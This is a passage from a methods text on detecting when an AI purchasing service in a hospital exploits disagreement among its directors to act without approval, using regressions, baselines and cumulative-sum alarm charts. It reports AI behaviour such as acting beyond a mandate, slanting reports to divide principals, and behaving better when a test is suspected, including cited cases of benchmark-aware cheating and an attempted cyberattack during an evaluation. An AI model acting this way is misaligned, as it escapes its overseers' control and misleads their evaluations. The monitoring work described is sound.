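A real effect of this kind would still appear after emergencies were separated out. If the service acted alone in 12% of decisions in ordinary high-conflict months and 24% in high-conflict emergencies, the high-conflict average would be 20%. The gap would then be 10 points, of which 4 would remain after the separation. In a regression, the evaluator separates emergencies by adding a term that equals 1 in emergency months and 0 in others. The service must not decide which months count as emergencies, because it could then use the label to excuse its own conduct.

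Sometimes the correction removes too much. If the directors argue about an order until stocks run out, their quarrel has caused the emergency that gave the service more discretion, and treating the emergency as an unrelated event would hide that. The evaluator should report the gap with and without the correction, and note which emergencies began with a late decision by the principals.

### Workload, novelty and delay

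A heavy workload can have the same effect as a shortage. In a busy month, the directors compete for the same budget and quarrel more often, and they have less time to answer the service. If their offices can answer 80 requests a month and receive 120, 40 will wait, and some of those will reach their deadlines unanswered.

New subjects also raise both measured conflict and autonomous action. When a regulator licenses a new drug, the directors have had no chance to agree on it and no standing permission covers it. To control for this, the evaluator can analyze new and familiar drugs separately.

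Delay is harder to handle because it has more than one cause. If the board is slow because directors are on holiday in August, the evaluator should subtract the effect. But if each director is sitting on requests that would help the other, the delay is part of the conflict. Recording why each answer was late would help the evaluator tell the two apart. Slow answers can also inflate K if the evaluator grades every dispute still open at the end of the month, so the evaluator should grade each question only once, based on the positions when the service acted or when a ruling arrived.

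The evaluator can add each of these to the regression as another term. The evaluator should choose the terms before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that makes the slope disappear.

### How much data the slope needs

A hospital group with four domains has 48 pairs of monthly figures after a year. If each pair is based on 100 decisions, about 8% of which lack approval, chance alone gives each percentage a standard error of 2.7 points. If the monthly conflict grade typically varies by 0.2 around its average, the standard error of the slope is about 2. An estimated slope of 5 could then reflect a true slope anywhere from about 1 to 9.

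Detecting a change in the slope takes more data, since both years' estimates are uncertain. With these figures, a rise from 5 to 8 between two years is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 28% of the time. With three times as much data in each year, that probability would be about 6%.

These calculations are optimistic because they treat months as independent, although one quarrel about antifungals may last from March to June, and because they omit the extra terms for emergencies and workload. A small organization may therefore need several years to detect a moderate steepening, and its directors, software or mandate may change in that time.

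### When the service divides its principals

Autonomous action can also cause conflict. Suppose nobody has a view on antifungal stocks until the service buys two months' supply without approval. The finance director sees the invoice and objects, and the medical director defends the purchase. Conflict and autonomous action both rise that month, but the action came first.

Reports can have this effect too. If the service tells the finance director about expired stock and the medical director about shortages, each will become surer of their position, even though every report is accurate. The service may also gain allies, such as doctors whose wards never run short, who may press the medical director to protect it from budget cuts.

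Government agencies have shaped their principals' opinions in similar ways. Caughey and colleagues describe research by Adler on the US Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers, which gained some autonomy in the early nineteenth century by managing what elected officials learned about the western territories. That autonomy did not last once the political situation changed. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Caughey and colleagues argue that an agency has autonomy "of the deepest sort" when its actions change politicians' preferences, although most models treat such changes as coming from outside. An evaluator who finds that the supply service causes the conflict has therefore found something at least as serious as the original suspicion.

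#### A lagged test

The order of events gives some evidence of whether conflict leads to autonomous action or the reverse. In the following table, the principals of two services quarrel in February and May. Both services act without approval equally often overall, but at different times.

| Month | Average conflict grade | Unapproved, first service | Unapproved, second service |
|---|---|---|---|
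| January | 0.2 | 8% | 12% |
| February | 0.6 | 8% | 8% |
| March | 0.2 | 12% | 8% |
| April | 0.2 | 8% | 12% |
| May | 0.6 | 8% | 8% |
| June | 0.2 | 12% | 8% |

A regression that compares figures from the same month gives both services a slope of −5, as if conflict made them more restrained. Yet the first service acts alone more often in the month after each quarrel, and the second in the month before. Two regressions on the previous month's figures can separate them:

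Aₜ = a₁ + b₁Kₜ₋₁ + c₁Aₜ₋₁ + e₁

Kₜ = a₂ + b₂Aₜ₋₁ + c₂Kₜ₋₁ + e₂

Here t is the month. A positive b₁ means that autonomous action tends to follow conflict, and a positive b₂ means that conflict tends to follow autonomous action. Of the two services, only the first has a positive b₁ and only the second a positive b₂. In practice, both coefficients can be positive for the same service if conflict lets it act autonomously and its actions then cause more conflict.

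Months are a coarse unit for disputes that may last only a few days. For each dispute, the evaluator can check whether the directors stated incompatible positions before or after the service first acted on the subject. In the antifungal case, the service bought the drug after both directors had stated their positions, so the purchase cannot have caused that dispute, though an earlier report from the service might have.

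The sequence of events doesn't prove cause, however. A service that expects an argument at Thursday's budget meeting may place its purchase order on Wednesday. The purchase would then come first, even though the expected conflict prompted it.

The hospital group could test whether the service's reports increase disagreement by tossing a coin each month to decide whether the service or a clerk writes the directors' briefing. If the directors disagree more after the service's briefings, over enough months to rule out chance, the briefings caused the difference.

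#### A change of principals

Caughey and colleagues explain that political scientists have often studied control over agencies by checking whether an agency's policy changed after control of Congress or the presidency changed. A similar comparison can help here because a new director may change the level of conflict for reasons unrelated to the service.

Suppose the finance director retires on a date fixed two years earlier, and the successor largely agrees with the medical director about drug reserves. The average conflict grade for reserves falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and unapproved actions on reserves fall from 14% to 9% of decisions. Over the same period, unapproved actions on equipment repairs, in which the finance director has no say, fall from 8% to 7%. This 1-point fall is an estimate of how much the rate for reserves would have fallen anyway, so the change of director accounts for the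 other 4 points. Dividing 4 by the 0.8 fall in the conflict grade gives a slope of 5 points per grade.

This comparison rules out causes that affect both domains equally, such as a software update. It fails if the new director answers requests faster, since unapproved actions would then decrease even if closer agreement had no effect. It also fails if the old director left because of quarrels the service had caused. The retirement is only one event, so a second change, preferably one that increases disagreement, would make the result much more convincing.

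### What people do when their principals disagree

Research on human institutions offers some evidence, though conflicting, on whether discretion rises or falls as principals disagree more. The findings may conflict because the effect depends on who disagrees. In *Ownership, empowerment, and productivity*, a study of electrical engineers in public and private employment, Langbein (2000) found that disagreement among mid-level managers widened the engineers' discretion, while disagreement among top executives and politicians reduced it. Both results concern principals who were important to the engineers and attentive to their work. Whether the employer was public or private made no difference to discretion.

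In a later paper, Langbein suggests that distance might matter because distant principals know little about what an employee is doing and the employee doesn't know what each of them wants. This uncertainty encourages caution. By contrast, an engineer whose two managers work down the hall can probably find out what each will tolerate.

For the supply service, the two directors are nearby principals and the health authority is a distant one. If the service behaved like the engineers, disputes between the directors would give a positive slope and disputes within the authority's leadership about what to require would give a negative one. A regression that combined the two kinds of dispute might then show no effect, so it should estimate a separate slope for each. The service may not behave like the engineers, who belong to one profession and have careers to protect.

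#### Judges and divided governments

The Court of Justice of the European Union faces a different risk, that governments will override its rulings. National courts ask it how to interpret EU law, and governments may submit their views before it answers. If enough governments dislike the answer, they can override it by changing the law. Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, found a strong correlation between the Court's rulings and the views governments had submitted. Legal merit alone did not explain the pattern, which was consistent with the Court responding to the risk of override.

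In *See You in Luxembourg?*, Cramér, Larsson and colleagues (2016) describe the data, which come from 3,845 legal questions put to the Court between 1997 and 2008. They coded each government's view and each ruling as favoring more European integration, favoring national sovereignty, or ambivalent. The net number of governments favoring integration had a correlation of 0.97 with the balance of the Court's rulings. This correlation is between averages over groups of questions, so individual rulings were less predictable. One government's view carried less weight than that of the European Commission, the EU's executive, but a united group of governments could carry as much.

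On 42% of the questions, the governments' views gave the Court no overall direction. On these questions, rulings for integration exceeded rulings for national sovereignty by 25 percentage points. The Court seems to have followed its own preference when its principals could not restrain it. However, this group combines questions on which equal numbers of governments took opposite sides (disputes, in the supply service's terms) with questions on which no government said anything (silence), so we can't tell how much of the Court's freedom came from disagreement.

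*Minoritarian Activism* (2016), Larsson's doctoral thesis, which includes the study with Naurin, argues more directly that the Court became powerful because governments were divided on most of the important issues. In this account, the Court can defy a majority of governments if at least a minority supports it, but it risks a backlash when governments unite. This is close to the spatial model in which principals can reverse an agent only by acting together.

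*Judicious judging* (Hermansen and Šadl, 2022), a study of the same Court, points the other way. Hermansen and Šadl argue that judges hold back when an issue divides their audiences, because a bold ruling would make the Court look partisan. They examined all 880 cases on the free movement of persons that national courts referred between 1963 and 2017. They counted a ruling as broad if it extended the EU's powers, let individuals rely on a provision of EU law directly for the first time or in more situations, or set out a strong new doctrine. They measured division by the spread in governments' attitudes to European integration, estimated from party manifestos. Because the manifestos are independent of the Court's records, the study avoids a built-in correlation between division and breadth.

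When division rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, a broad ruling became 30% less likely, and the Court became 69% more likely to use a larger panel of judges. In a smaller comparison of 66 cases, matched by EU size and the number of governments that submitted views, broad rulings were 23 percentage points less common when those governments disagreed. *The European Court of Justice, an able and unwilling lawmaker* (Šadl and Hermansen, 2024) reports the same pattern in 920 judgments.

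The 880 cases are weaker evidence than 880 independent cases would be, because governments' general attitudes change slowly and cases decided around the same time share nearly the same level of division. Anything else that changed over those decades could have contributed to the result. A supply service's monthly conflict grades could have the same problem if one long quarrel dominated several months.

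Hermansen and Šadl also show how a simple comparison can hide a real effect. Cases that interested many governments were more likely to end in broad rulings, while division among governments made such rulings less likely. The predicted chance of a broad ruling was 20% when interest and division were both high, and 18% when both were low. An evaluator who compared only these figures would conclude that politics made no difference. Similarly, the supply service might act alone more often in disputes but ask more often about expensive items, which its directors also argue about most. Its slope could then be zero even though it exploited disagreement, so the regression should include the stakes.

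Both accounts of the Court may be right, because Larsson and Naurin studied which side the Court took, while Hermansen and Šadl studied how far its rulings reached. When governments are split, a court could follow its own preference but write a narrower ruling. Similarly, a supply service might place more unapproved orders during quarrels, but smaller ones. The evaluator should therefore run the regression twice, once on the number of unapproved actions and once on their value.

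#### More overseers

Adding overseers may weaken them even if they don't disagree more. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed US federal executives in 2007 and 2008. A third of the executives they approached answered at least part of the survey, giving 2,225 respondents in 128 agencies. Executives estimated how many congressional committees actively oversaw their agency, in bands such as "1–2" and "3–4", and rated the influence of the White House and of the committees. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a scale from −4, where Congress dominates completely, to +4, where the White House does.

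Agencies with more committees reported relatively more influence for the White House. Across 95 agencies, moving up one band raised the score by 0.22, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Among executives within the same agency, the difference was only about 0.07. The supply service's regression could show a similar contrast, so each domain needs its own starting level. Otherwise, permanent differences between drugs and equipment would affect the slope.

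Clinton and colleagues also checked for reverse causation, since committees might multiply in response to a president's growing control. Executives who reported rising White House involvement or more political appointees did not report more committees. Agencies that carried out the president's main priorities did have more committees, but the comparison between agencies already accounted for that. These checks rely on a single survey, and following the same agencies over time would be a stronger test.

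Clinton and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the number of committees from the effect of disagreement among them. For 30 agencies, they estimated the political position of each committee's median member. The number of committees still had a detectable effect on influence, but the spread of these positions did not. The result fits Gailmard's argument that each overseer may leave the checking to others, but Clinton and colleagues describe the evidence as rather weak, since nearly every agency had committees that were both numerous and divided.

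The study has two other limits as a guide to the slope. It measures the balance of power between two principals, so an agency that escapes Congress may just be obeying the White House more. The same executives also reported both the number of committees and their influence, so an executive who finds Congress chaotic may report more committees and less influence for them. Clinton and colleagues reply that people who confused oversight with influence would have produced the opposite pattern. The practical lesson for the supply service is to enter the number of principals as a separate term in the regression.

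### Obedient or beyond control

Whatever its sign, the slope can't establish why the service acts as it does, because different explanations can predict the same data. This problem is called observational equivalence. For example, if nobody ever reverses an agent's decisions, the agent could be obeying its principals, or they could have lost control of it.

A flat slope is ambiguous. If the service never acts without approval, A is zero every month and so is the slope. The service may be doing what its principals want, or it may be sending them requests that they approve without reading. Counting the principals' interventions doesn't resolve this, because frequent interventions can mean that control works or that it has already failed. Clinton and colleagues point out that Congress may be most visibly active where it has failed to direct an agency, and that an agency may obey committees that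 never act if it expects trouble for offending them.

A steepening slope has at least three explanations. The service may have learned that quarrelling directors can't stop it. It may be trying to protect patients from a board that rules too late. Or it may lose track of whose instruction has priority when instructions conflict, as some models did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. All three would produce the same rise in unapproved actions, and in each case the service would be exercising taken discretion. The remedy is tighter limits on the service in the first case, a faster board in the second, and clearer rules or a better model in the third.

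A deliberate change might separate these explanations where more observation of the same kind won't. To test for obedience, the principals could jointly give an instruction that departs from the service's usual practice, such as moving a fifth of glove orders to another supplier for three months. An obedient service will comply, while one beyond their control may carry on as before or find reasons to delay. The instruction should have a real purpose, so that the service can't recognize it as a test and behave differently.

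The board could also promise to rule within a day on disputes in half of the domains, chosen at random. If unapproved actions become less frequent in those domains, slow rulings were at least part of the cause. If the service keeps acting before rulings that it knows will arrive in time, patient safety no longer explains why it acts early, though confusion about priorities still might. Giving the service old disputes with one clear order of priority would test for that confusion.

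## Setting baselines and alarm limits

An act-without-ruling rate of 20% is hard to interpret without an expected rate to compare it with. The baseline is the level of a measure when the service stays within its granted discretion, and an alarm limit is how far above the baseline a figure can go before someone must investigate. The principals should choose both before they see the figures, for the same reason that an evaluator should fix the terms of a regression in advance.

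### Four possible baselines

The written mandate gives the simplest baseline. If the mandate sends every dispute to the board and grants no interim powers, the expected number of decisions before a ruling is zero. That defines what the service may do but poorly predicts what will happen. When the board meets once a week, some offers will lapse before it rules, so a baseline of zero would set off an alarm nearly every month and people would learn to ignore the alarm.

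An early supervised period gives a more realistic baseline. People check every decision for the first few months and use the rate they observe. Factories do much the same with control charts, which plot a measure over time against set limits. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that the expected mean on such a chart is typically either a target or an estimate from preliminary data.

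A baseline measured during a trial can come out too low because a new service gets unusual attention. If the directors answer within the hour, the service seldom has to choose between waiting and acting. The trial may also be too short to measure the rate precisely. Three months at 100 disputes a month might give a rate of 20%, but with only 300 disputes the true rate could be between about 15.5% and 24.5%.

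A comparable unit run by people can show whether using an AI matters. Suppose the buyers at another hospital group act before a ruling in 15% of their disputes. Some of the difference from the AI's rate may come from record-keeping, since a buyer who settles a dispute with a quick call to the finance director may log neither the dispute nor the answer. The other group may also have a faster board or cheaper drugs. Human staff exceed their mandates too, so matching their rate would show only that the AI is no worse than they are.

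The hospital group could also keep a fixed set of past disputes and replay them to each new version of the service. The new version reads the directors' original messages but not the board's later ruling, and any orders it places are not carried out. Because every version faces the same cases, a small set can reveal a change that would be hard to detect in live data. Suppose the old version acted before a ruling in 40 of 200 replayed disputes and the new one does so in 50. If these were two unrelated samples, they would be weak evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. But if the new version acted early in 15 disputes where the old one had waited, and waited in only 5 where the old one had acted, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

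If the new version sends the medical director a question during a replay that the old one never sent, somebody has to invent the answer. The cases also age, and a set from 2026 will contain no disputes over drugs licensed in 2028. More seriously, the model may detect signs that it is being tested.

None of the four is good enough alone. The mandate should define which decisions count as taken discretion, and the supervised period should supply the first expected rate. The human-run unit is a rough check on that rate, and replays are most useful when the model or its software changes.

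### Fixed references and rolling averages

The group has to decide whether to update its baseline, whichever one it starts with. A common choice is a rolling average, where each month is compared with the average of the previous 12. This baseline adjusts automatically to new circumstances, but it also adjusts to slow drift, which makes the drift harder to detect.

Suppose the act-without-ruling rate rises by half a percentage point every month. The average of the previous 12 months is centered six and a half months back, so after the first year the current rate is always 3.25 points above it, a gap small enough to be mistaken for chance. After 40 months the rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the gap is still 3.25 points.

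A fixed reference would reveal the doubling, but it becomes outdated. If the board starts to rule faster, the rate could fall to 10% with no change in the service's behavior. The service could then become twice as ready to act alone before the rate exceeded the old reference of 20%.

The group should therefore use both a rolling average and a fixed reference. The rolling average is better at showing a sudden change, such as the effect of a software update in March, while the fixed reference shows how far the service has moved since its principals last agreed on what was acceptable. Only the principals should be able to replace the fixed reference, because an evaluator who quietly reset it every January would turn it into a rolling average that updates once a year. The principals should record the date and reason for any replacement, and the report should keep showing the old reference.

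Both comparisons need an adjustment for the mix of cases. At the earlier example's rates of 80% for urgent disputes and 5% for routine ones, a month with 30 urgent and 70 routine disputes should have 24 + 3.5 = 27.5 early decisions, compared with July's 20. A count of 28 in such a month is unremarkable, although it is 40% above the unadjusted baseline. The adjustment works only for differences that the log records. As with emergency months, someone other than the service should decide which disputes are urgent.

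### When the principals grant more discretion

A baseline can also become outdated when the principals change what the service may do. Data from working AI agents suggest this can happen within months.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through Anthropic's public API. One measure was turn length, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

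The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so an evaluator who tracked only typical turns would have seen no change. The supply service should therefore track its largest disputed purchases as well as its average ones.

The length grew smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. A supply service's discretion could likewise expand without any change to its model.

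After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have brought more tightly defined work. This shows why the mix of cases matters, because turns could have become shorter overall even if every existing user gave Claude as much freedom as before.

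More experienced users also supervised Claude Code differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action first, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions, which would account for part of the difference.

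Either figure alone would be misleading, because automatic approval suggests that users are giving up control, while interruptions suggest that they are tightening it. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If interventions in the supply service fell by that much, an evaluator would need to know whether the service's work had also improved.

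Claude Code's questions also limited its autonomy. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. On the public interface, however, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and only 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. The study covers one company's models, and most of its strongest results concern software engineering, where people can test an agent's work by running it. Its users were also mostly directing an agent alone, so the study doesn't measure what happens when principals disagree.

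A later figure from the same company shows much faster growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. The company chose to work this way, so the growth is in granted discretion. A February baseline for any measure that changed this fast would have been useless by August.

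Each new grant therefore needs an entry in the baseline file with its date, scope, expiry and the names of the principals who gave it. The evaluator should then recalculate earlier months as if the grant had been in force. Suppose that on May 1 the principals allow the service to buy up to one month's stock of any disputed critical drug. From January to April, the service made 80 of 400 disputed decisions before a ruling, and the new rule would have covered 48 of them. That leaves 32 of 400, so the baseline for taken discretion falls from 20% to 8%. If the evaluator skips this correction, taken discretion can rise from 8% to 20% of disputes without exceeding the old baseline.

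### A limit for one month

Monthly counts vary by chance even if a service never changes, so an alarm limit has to allow for that variation. Suppose there are 100 disputes a month and the baseline is 20%. The expected number of decisions before a ruling is 100 × 0.20 = 20. If the disputes are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far monthly counts typically stray from 20, is √(100 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 4. Control charts conventionally put the limit three standard deviations above the mean, here 20 + 3 × 4 = 32, so a count of 33 or more sets off the alarm.

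If the rate stays at 20%, the probability of such a count is about 0.16% under the binomial distribution. A false alarm would therefore occur on average about once every 645 months, or 54 years.

The limit is much worse at detecting a modest rise. If the rate rises to 25%, the expected count is 25, and 33 or more early decisions occur in only one month in 22. The chance of a whole year without an alarm is 58%. By the time the alarm comes, the service will have made, on average, about 110 more early decisions than it would have at the old rate.

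Small counts also make the alarm less sensitive. The service in the earlier example filled 30 of 40 gaps with its own default. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 2.7, so a limit three standard deviations above 30 is about 38, and only a month with 39 or 40 defaults would set off the alarm. For the default-fill rate, the evaluator should pool several months or use a different kind of chart.

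Disputes also come in clusters, because one quarrel about antifungals can affect several orders. If 100 disputes are really 25 quarrels of four orders each, and the service treats all the orders in a quarrel alike, the standard deviation doubles to 8. A limit of 32 would produce a false alarm about one month in 21, and the correct limit would be 44. The evaluator can avoid this by counting quarrels instead of orders, but this leaves fewer cases.

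### Adding up small excesses

A single-month limit ignores the months before. Counts of 26, 27 and 28 in a row are suspicious together, even though each is well below 32. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds such excesses together:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 22.5)

Here Xₜ is the number of decisions before a ruling in month t, and S starts at zero. The reference value of 22.5 is halfway between the 20 expected at baseline and the 25 that the group wants to detect. At a rate of 20%, S falls by 2.5 a month on average and keeps returning to zero, while at 25% it rises by 2.5 a month on average. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 16.

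| Month | Decisions before a ruling | Minus 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| February | 26 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| March | 23 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| April | 27 | +4.5 | 8.5 |
| May | 24 | +1.5 | 10.0 |
| June | 28 | +5.5 | 15.5 |
| July | 22 | −0.5 | 15.0 |
| August | 29 | +6.5 | 21.5 |

January's total would be −3.5, but the formula raises it to zero so that quiet months cannot offset later, busier ones. The alarm sounds in August, although no single month comes near the limit of 32.

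At 2.5 a month, the total would take 16 ÷ 2.5 = 6.4 months to reach the limit. It usually overshoots the limit, so the average time to an alarm is about seven months. The cumulative chart therefore detects the same rise about three times as fast as the single-month limit, with about the same rate of false alarms, roughly one in 650 months by a standard approximation.

Evidence from other fields also favors cumulative-sum charts for detecting gradual drift. *GeomHerd* (2026), a study of herding among simulated agents, compared a cumulative-sum chart with a single-point limit on a noisy signal whose average rose steadily. With false-alarm rates matched, the median detection delay was 28 steps for the chart and 49 for the limit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, describes cumulative sums as effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes.

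The single-month limit is better at detecting large jumps. If the rate rises to 40%, the limit triggers an alarm in the first month 94% of the time, compared with 62% for a cumulative total starting from zero. The group can run both charts, which would produce somewhat more false alarms, at most one in about 27 years.

A rise smaller than the one the chart is designed for can go undetected for a long time. At 22%, each month still subtracts 0.5 from the total on average, so an alarm comes only when chance produces a run of high months, which typically takes more than three years. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves more generally that a monitor tuned to one size of change can let a smaller, steady excess accumulate in proportion to time, while one that tests for many sizes at once keeps the total excess bounded. In two simulated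 settings with 100 steps, the expected excess was about 14 violations in each under the broader monitor, compared with 35 and 24 under the narrow one.

Those results assume an adversary that adapts to the monitor, and nothing suggests that a supply service would hold its rate at 22% on purpose. But the rate could settle there by accident, and two extra decisions a month add up to 24 a year. A second chart with a reference value of 21 would detect this sooner, though it would need a higher limit to avoid extra false alarms.

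### How many false alarms to accept

Nothing in the mathematics requires a limit of 16. A lower limit gives earlier warning and more false alarms. The following figures are approximate.

| Limit | Months to an alarm if the rate rises to 25% | Months between false alarms if it stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 60 |
| 12 | 5 | 200 |
| 16 | 7 | 650 |
| 32 | 13 | 80,000 |

The delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit, and *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) derives the same property for the detector it proposes for groups of AI agents. The time between false alarms grows far faster. If investigating an alarm takes one person two days, one false alarm in five years adds little work, and a hospital group with a single chart should probably choose a limit of 8 over 16. With 20 charts, covering several measures in each domain of work, a limit of 8 would produce a false alarm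 about every three months, while a limit of 16 would produce one every two or three years.

*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, shows why one organization cannot simply reuse another's alarm limit. Its tests applied the same limit to three cohorts. All 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and 7 of the 8 missed changes from another. The paper therefore recommends no default limit. It advises fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating the limit on normal data from the population in question, and recalibrating it when that population changes.

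*Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated a monitor for AI agents and set its limits by resampling the behavior of agents that had passed validation. All ten validated agents stayed at 60% to 90% of their limits, while the seven agents with injected drift exceeded theirs by factors of 3.3 to 8.3. The two groups were widely separated, but the injected drift was large, so the test gives little evidence of whether the monitor would detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

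A carefully calibrated alarm limit can still perform badly if the baseline is wrong. Suppose the supervised period gave an estimate of 20% but the true rate was 22%, an error that could easily occur with 300 disputes. With a limit of 16, false alarms would then come about every 40 months instead of every 650. An estimate that was too high would delay real alarms. An evaluator should therefore extend the supervised period, or revise the estimate after a year of data that shows no sign of drift, with the principals' approval.

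### Whether any number means too much

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise an objection that applies to all of these limits. They ask what value would indicate excessive risk on the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed for automated AI research. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on automation, but that neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits.

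A control chart doesn't answer this objection. A count of 33 shows that the rate has probably risen above 20%, but 20% may already have been too high, and a service whose rate was too high from the start and stayed there would never set off an alarm. A rise to 25% might also be harmless if the extra decisions were all about gloves.

However, the principals can base some limits on what they can correct or tolerate, and they should use these alongside the statistical limits. Suppose the board has time to review 30 early decisions a month while the suppliers will still take the goods back. Above 30, some purchases become final before anyone has checked them, whatever the baseline was. The principals might also decide that no irreversible purchase above $100,000 is acceptable without a ruling. An alarm on the control chart means that someone should find out what changed, while a breach of one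 of these limits should suspend the service's power to make that kind of purchase.

A threshold set in advance can still leave room for argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A limit like "33 of 100 disputes" is less open to interpretation, though people can still argue about what counts as a dispute. But Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who warned that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk that prompted it.

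Their alternative is to test people's understanding. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can, and repeated failures bring wider restrictions. For the supply service, an auditor could pick five disputed purchases each quarter and ask the directors what the service bought, whose instruction it followed and why it didn't wait.

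An audit would be a good addition, since a failed audit leads directly to a remedy and a high percentage doesn't. But the auditor also needs a pass mark, so there is still a threshold to set. The audit also tests something different from discretion, because a finance director might explain a purchase perfectly without ever having agreed to it.

### When the model suspects a test

Replayed disputes are useful only if the service treats them like real ones, and research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives reasons to doubt that it will. In one test reported in AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The post also reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill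 and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not measure how misleading the test was. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measure from Anthropic's own audits, which examined the model's internal states. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But, as cheema points out, the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

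A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

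If the supply service's model reacted similarly, a new version could look more patient than the old one in replays only because it was better at recognizing them. This error would be hard to detect from the replays alone, because a safer model would produce the same result as one that was better at recognizing replays.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the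 model suspects that nothing is real. So if a new version of the supply service orders a $180,000 reserve against a director's ban in a replay, the group should not excuse the order on the grounds that the model guessed it would have no real effect.

The group can check good replay results by comparing replays with live work. Suppose the current version acted before a ruling in 20% of live disputes but in only 8% of the same disputes when they were replayed. Its replay figures then understate how often it acts early in live work, so a replay figure of 8% for a new version would not be reassuring. The group can't use the difference as a fixed correction, because the new version may be better or worse at spotting a replay.

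A safer method is to run the new version beside the old one on disputes as they arise. Both read the same messages, but only the old version's orders reach the suppliers. Because the cases are current, the new version has fewer clues that its orders don't count. It may still detect that no supplier replies to it. The group should therefore follow this trial with a supervised period in which the new version handles a few real disputes and a person can cancel each order before it is sent.

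## Separating legitimate emergencies from growing discretion

A real emergency can raise all three measures at once, even if the supply service is no more willing to act alone than before. Suppose a manufacturer recalls an antibiotic on a Friday evening. The directors disagree about whether to pay another supplier three times the usual price, and the drug will run out before the board can meet. If the service buys the drug while they still disagree, the unresolved-conflict share rises. The default-fill rate also rises, because no instruction covers buying from the only supplier with stock. Conflict and unapproved action both increase that month, so they also appear more closely linked.

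Excusing every emergency would create the opposite problem, because the service could take any amount of discretion and call it an emergency. The principals therefore need to define what counts as an emergency before one happens, and someone other than the service has to apply the definition.

### Conditions to fix in advance

An emergency action is legitimate if it meets five conditions that the principals wrote into the mandate beforehand: a listed trigger has occurred, someone other than the AI has confirmed it, the service does no more than the need requires, its permission expires at a set time, and the principals review the action afterwards and decide whether to ratify it.

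Hospital record systems offer a model for handling emergencies. Doctors sometimes need a patient record they aren't authorized to open, so many systems let them override the restriction, which is known as breaking the glass. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review.

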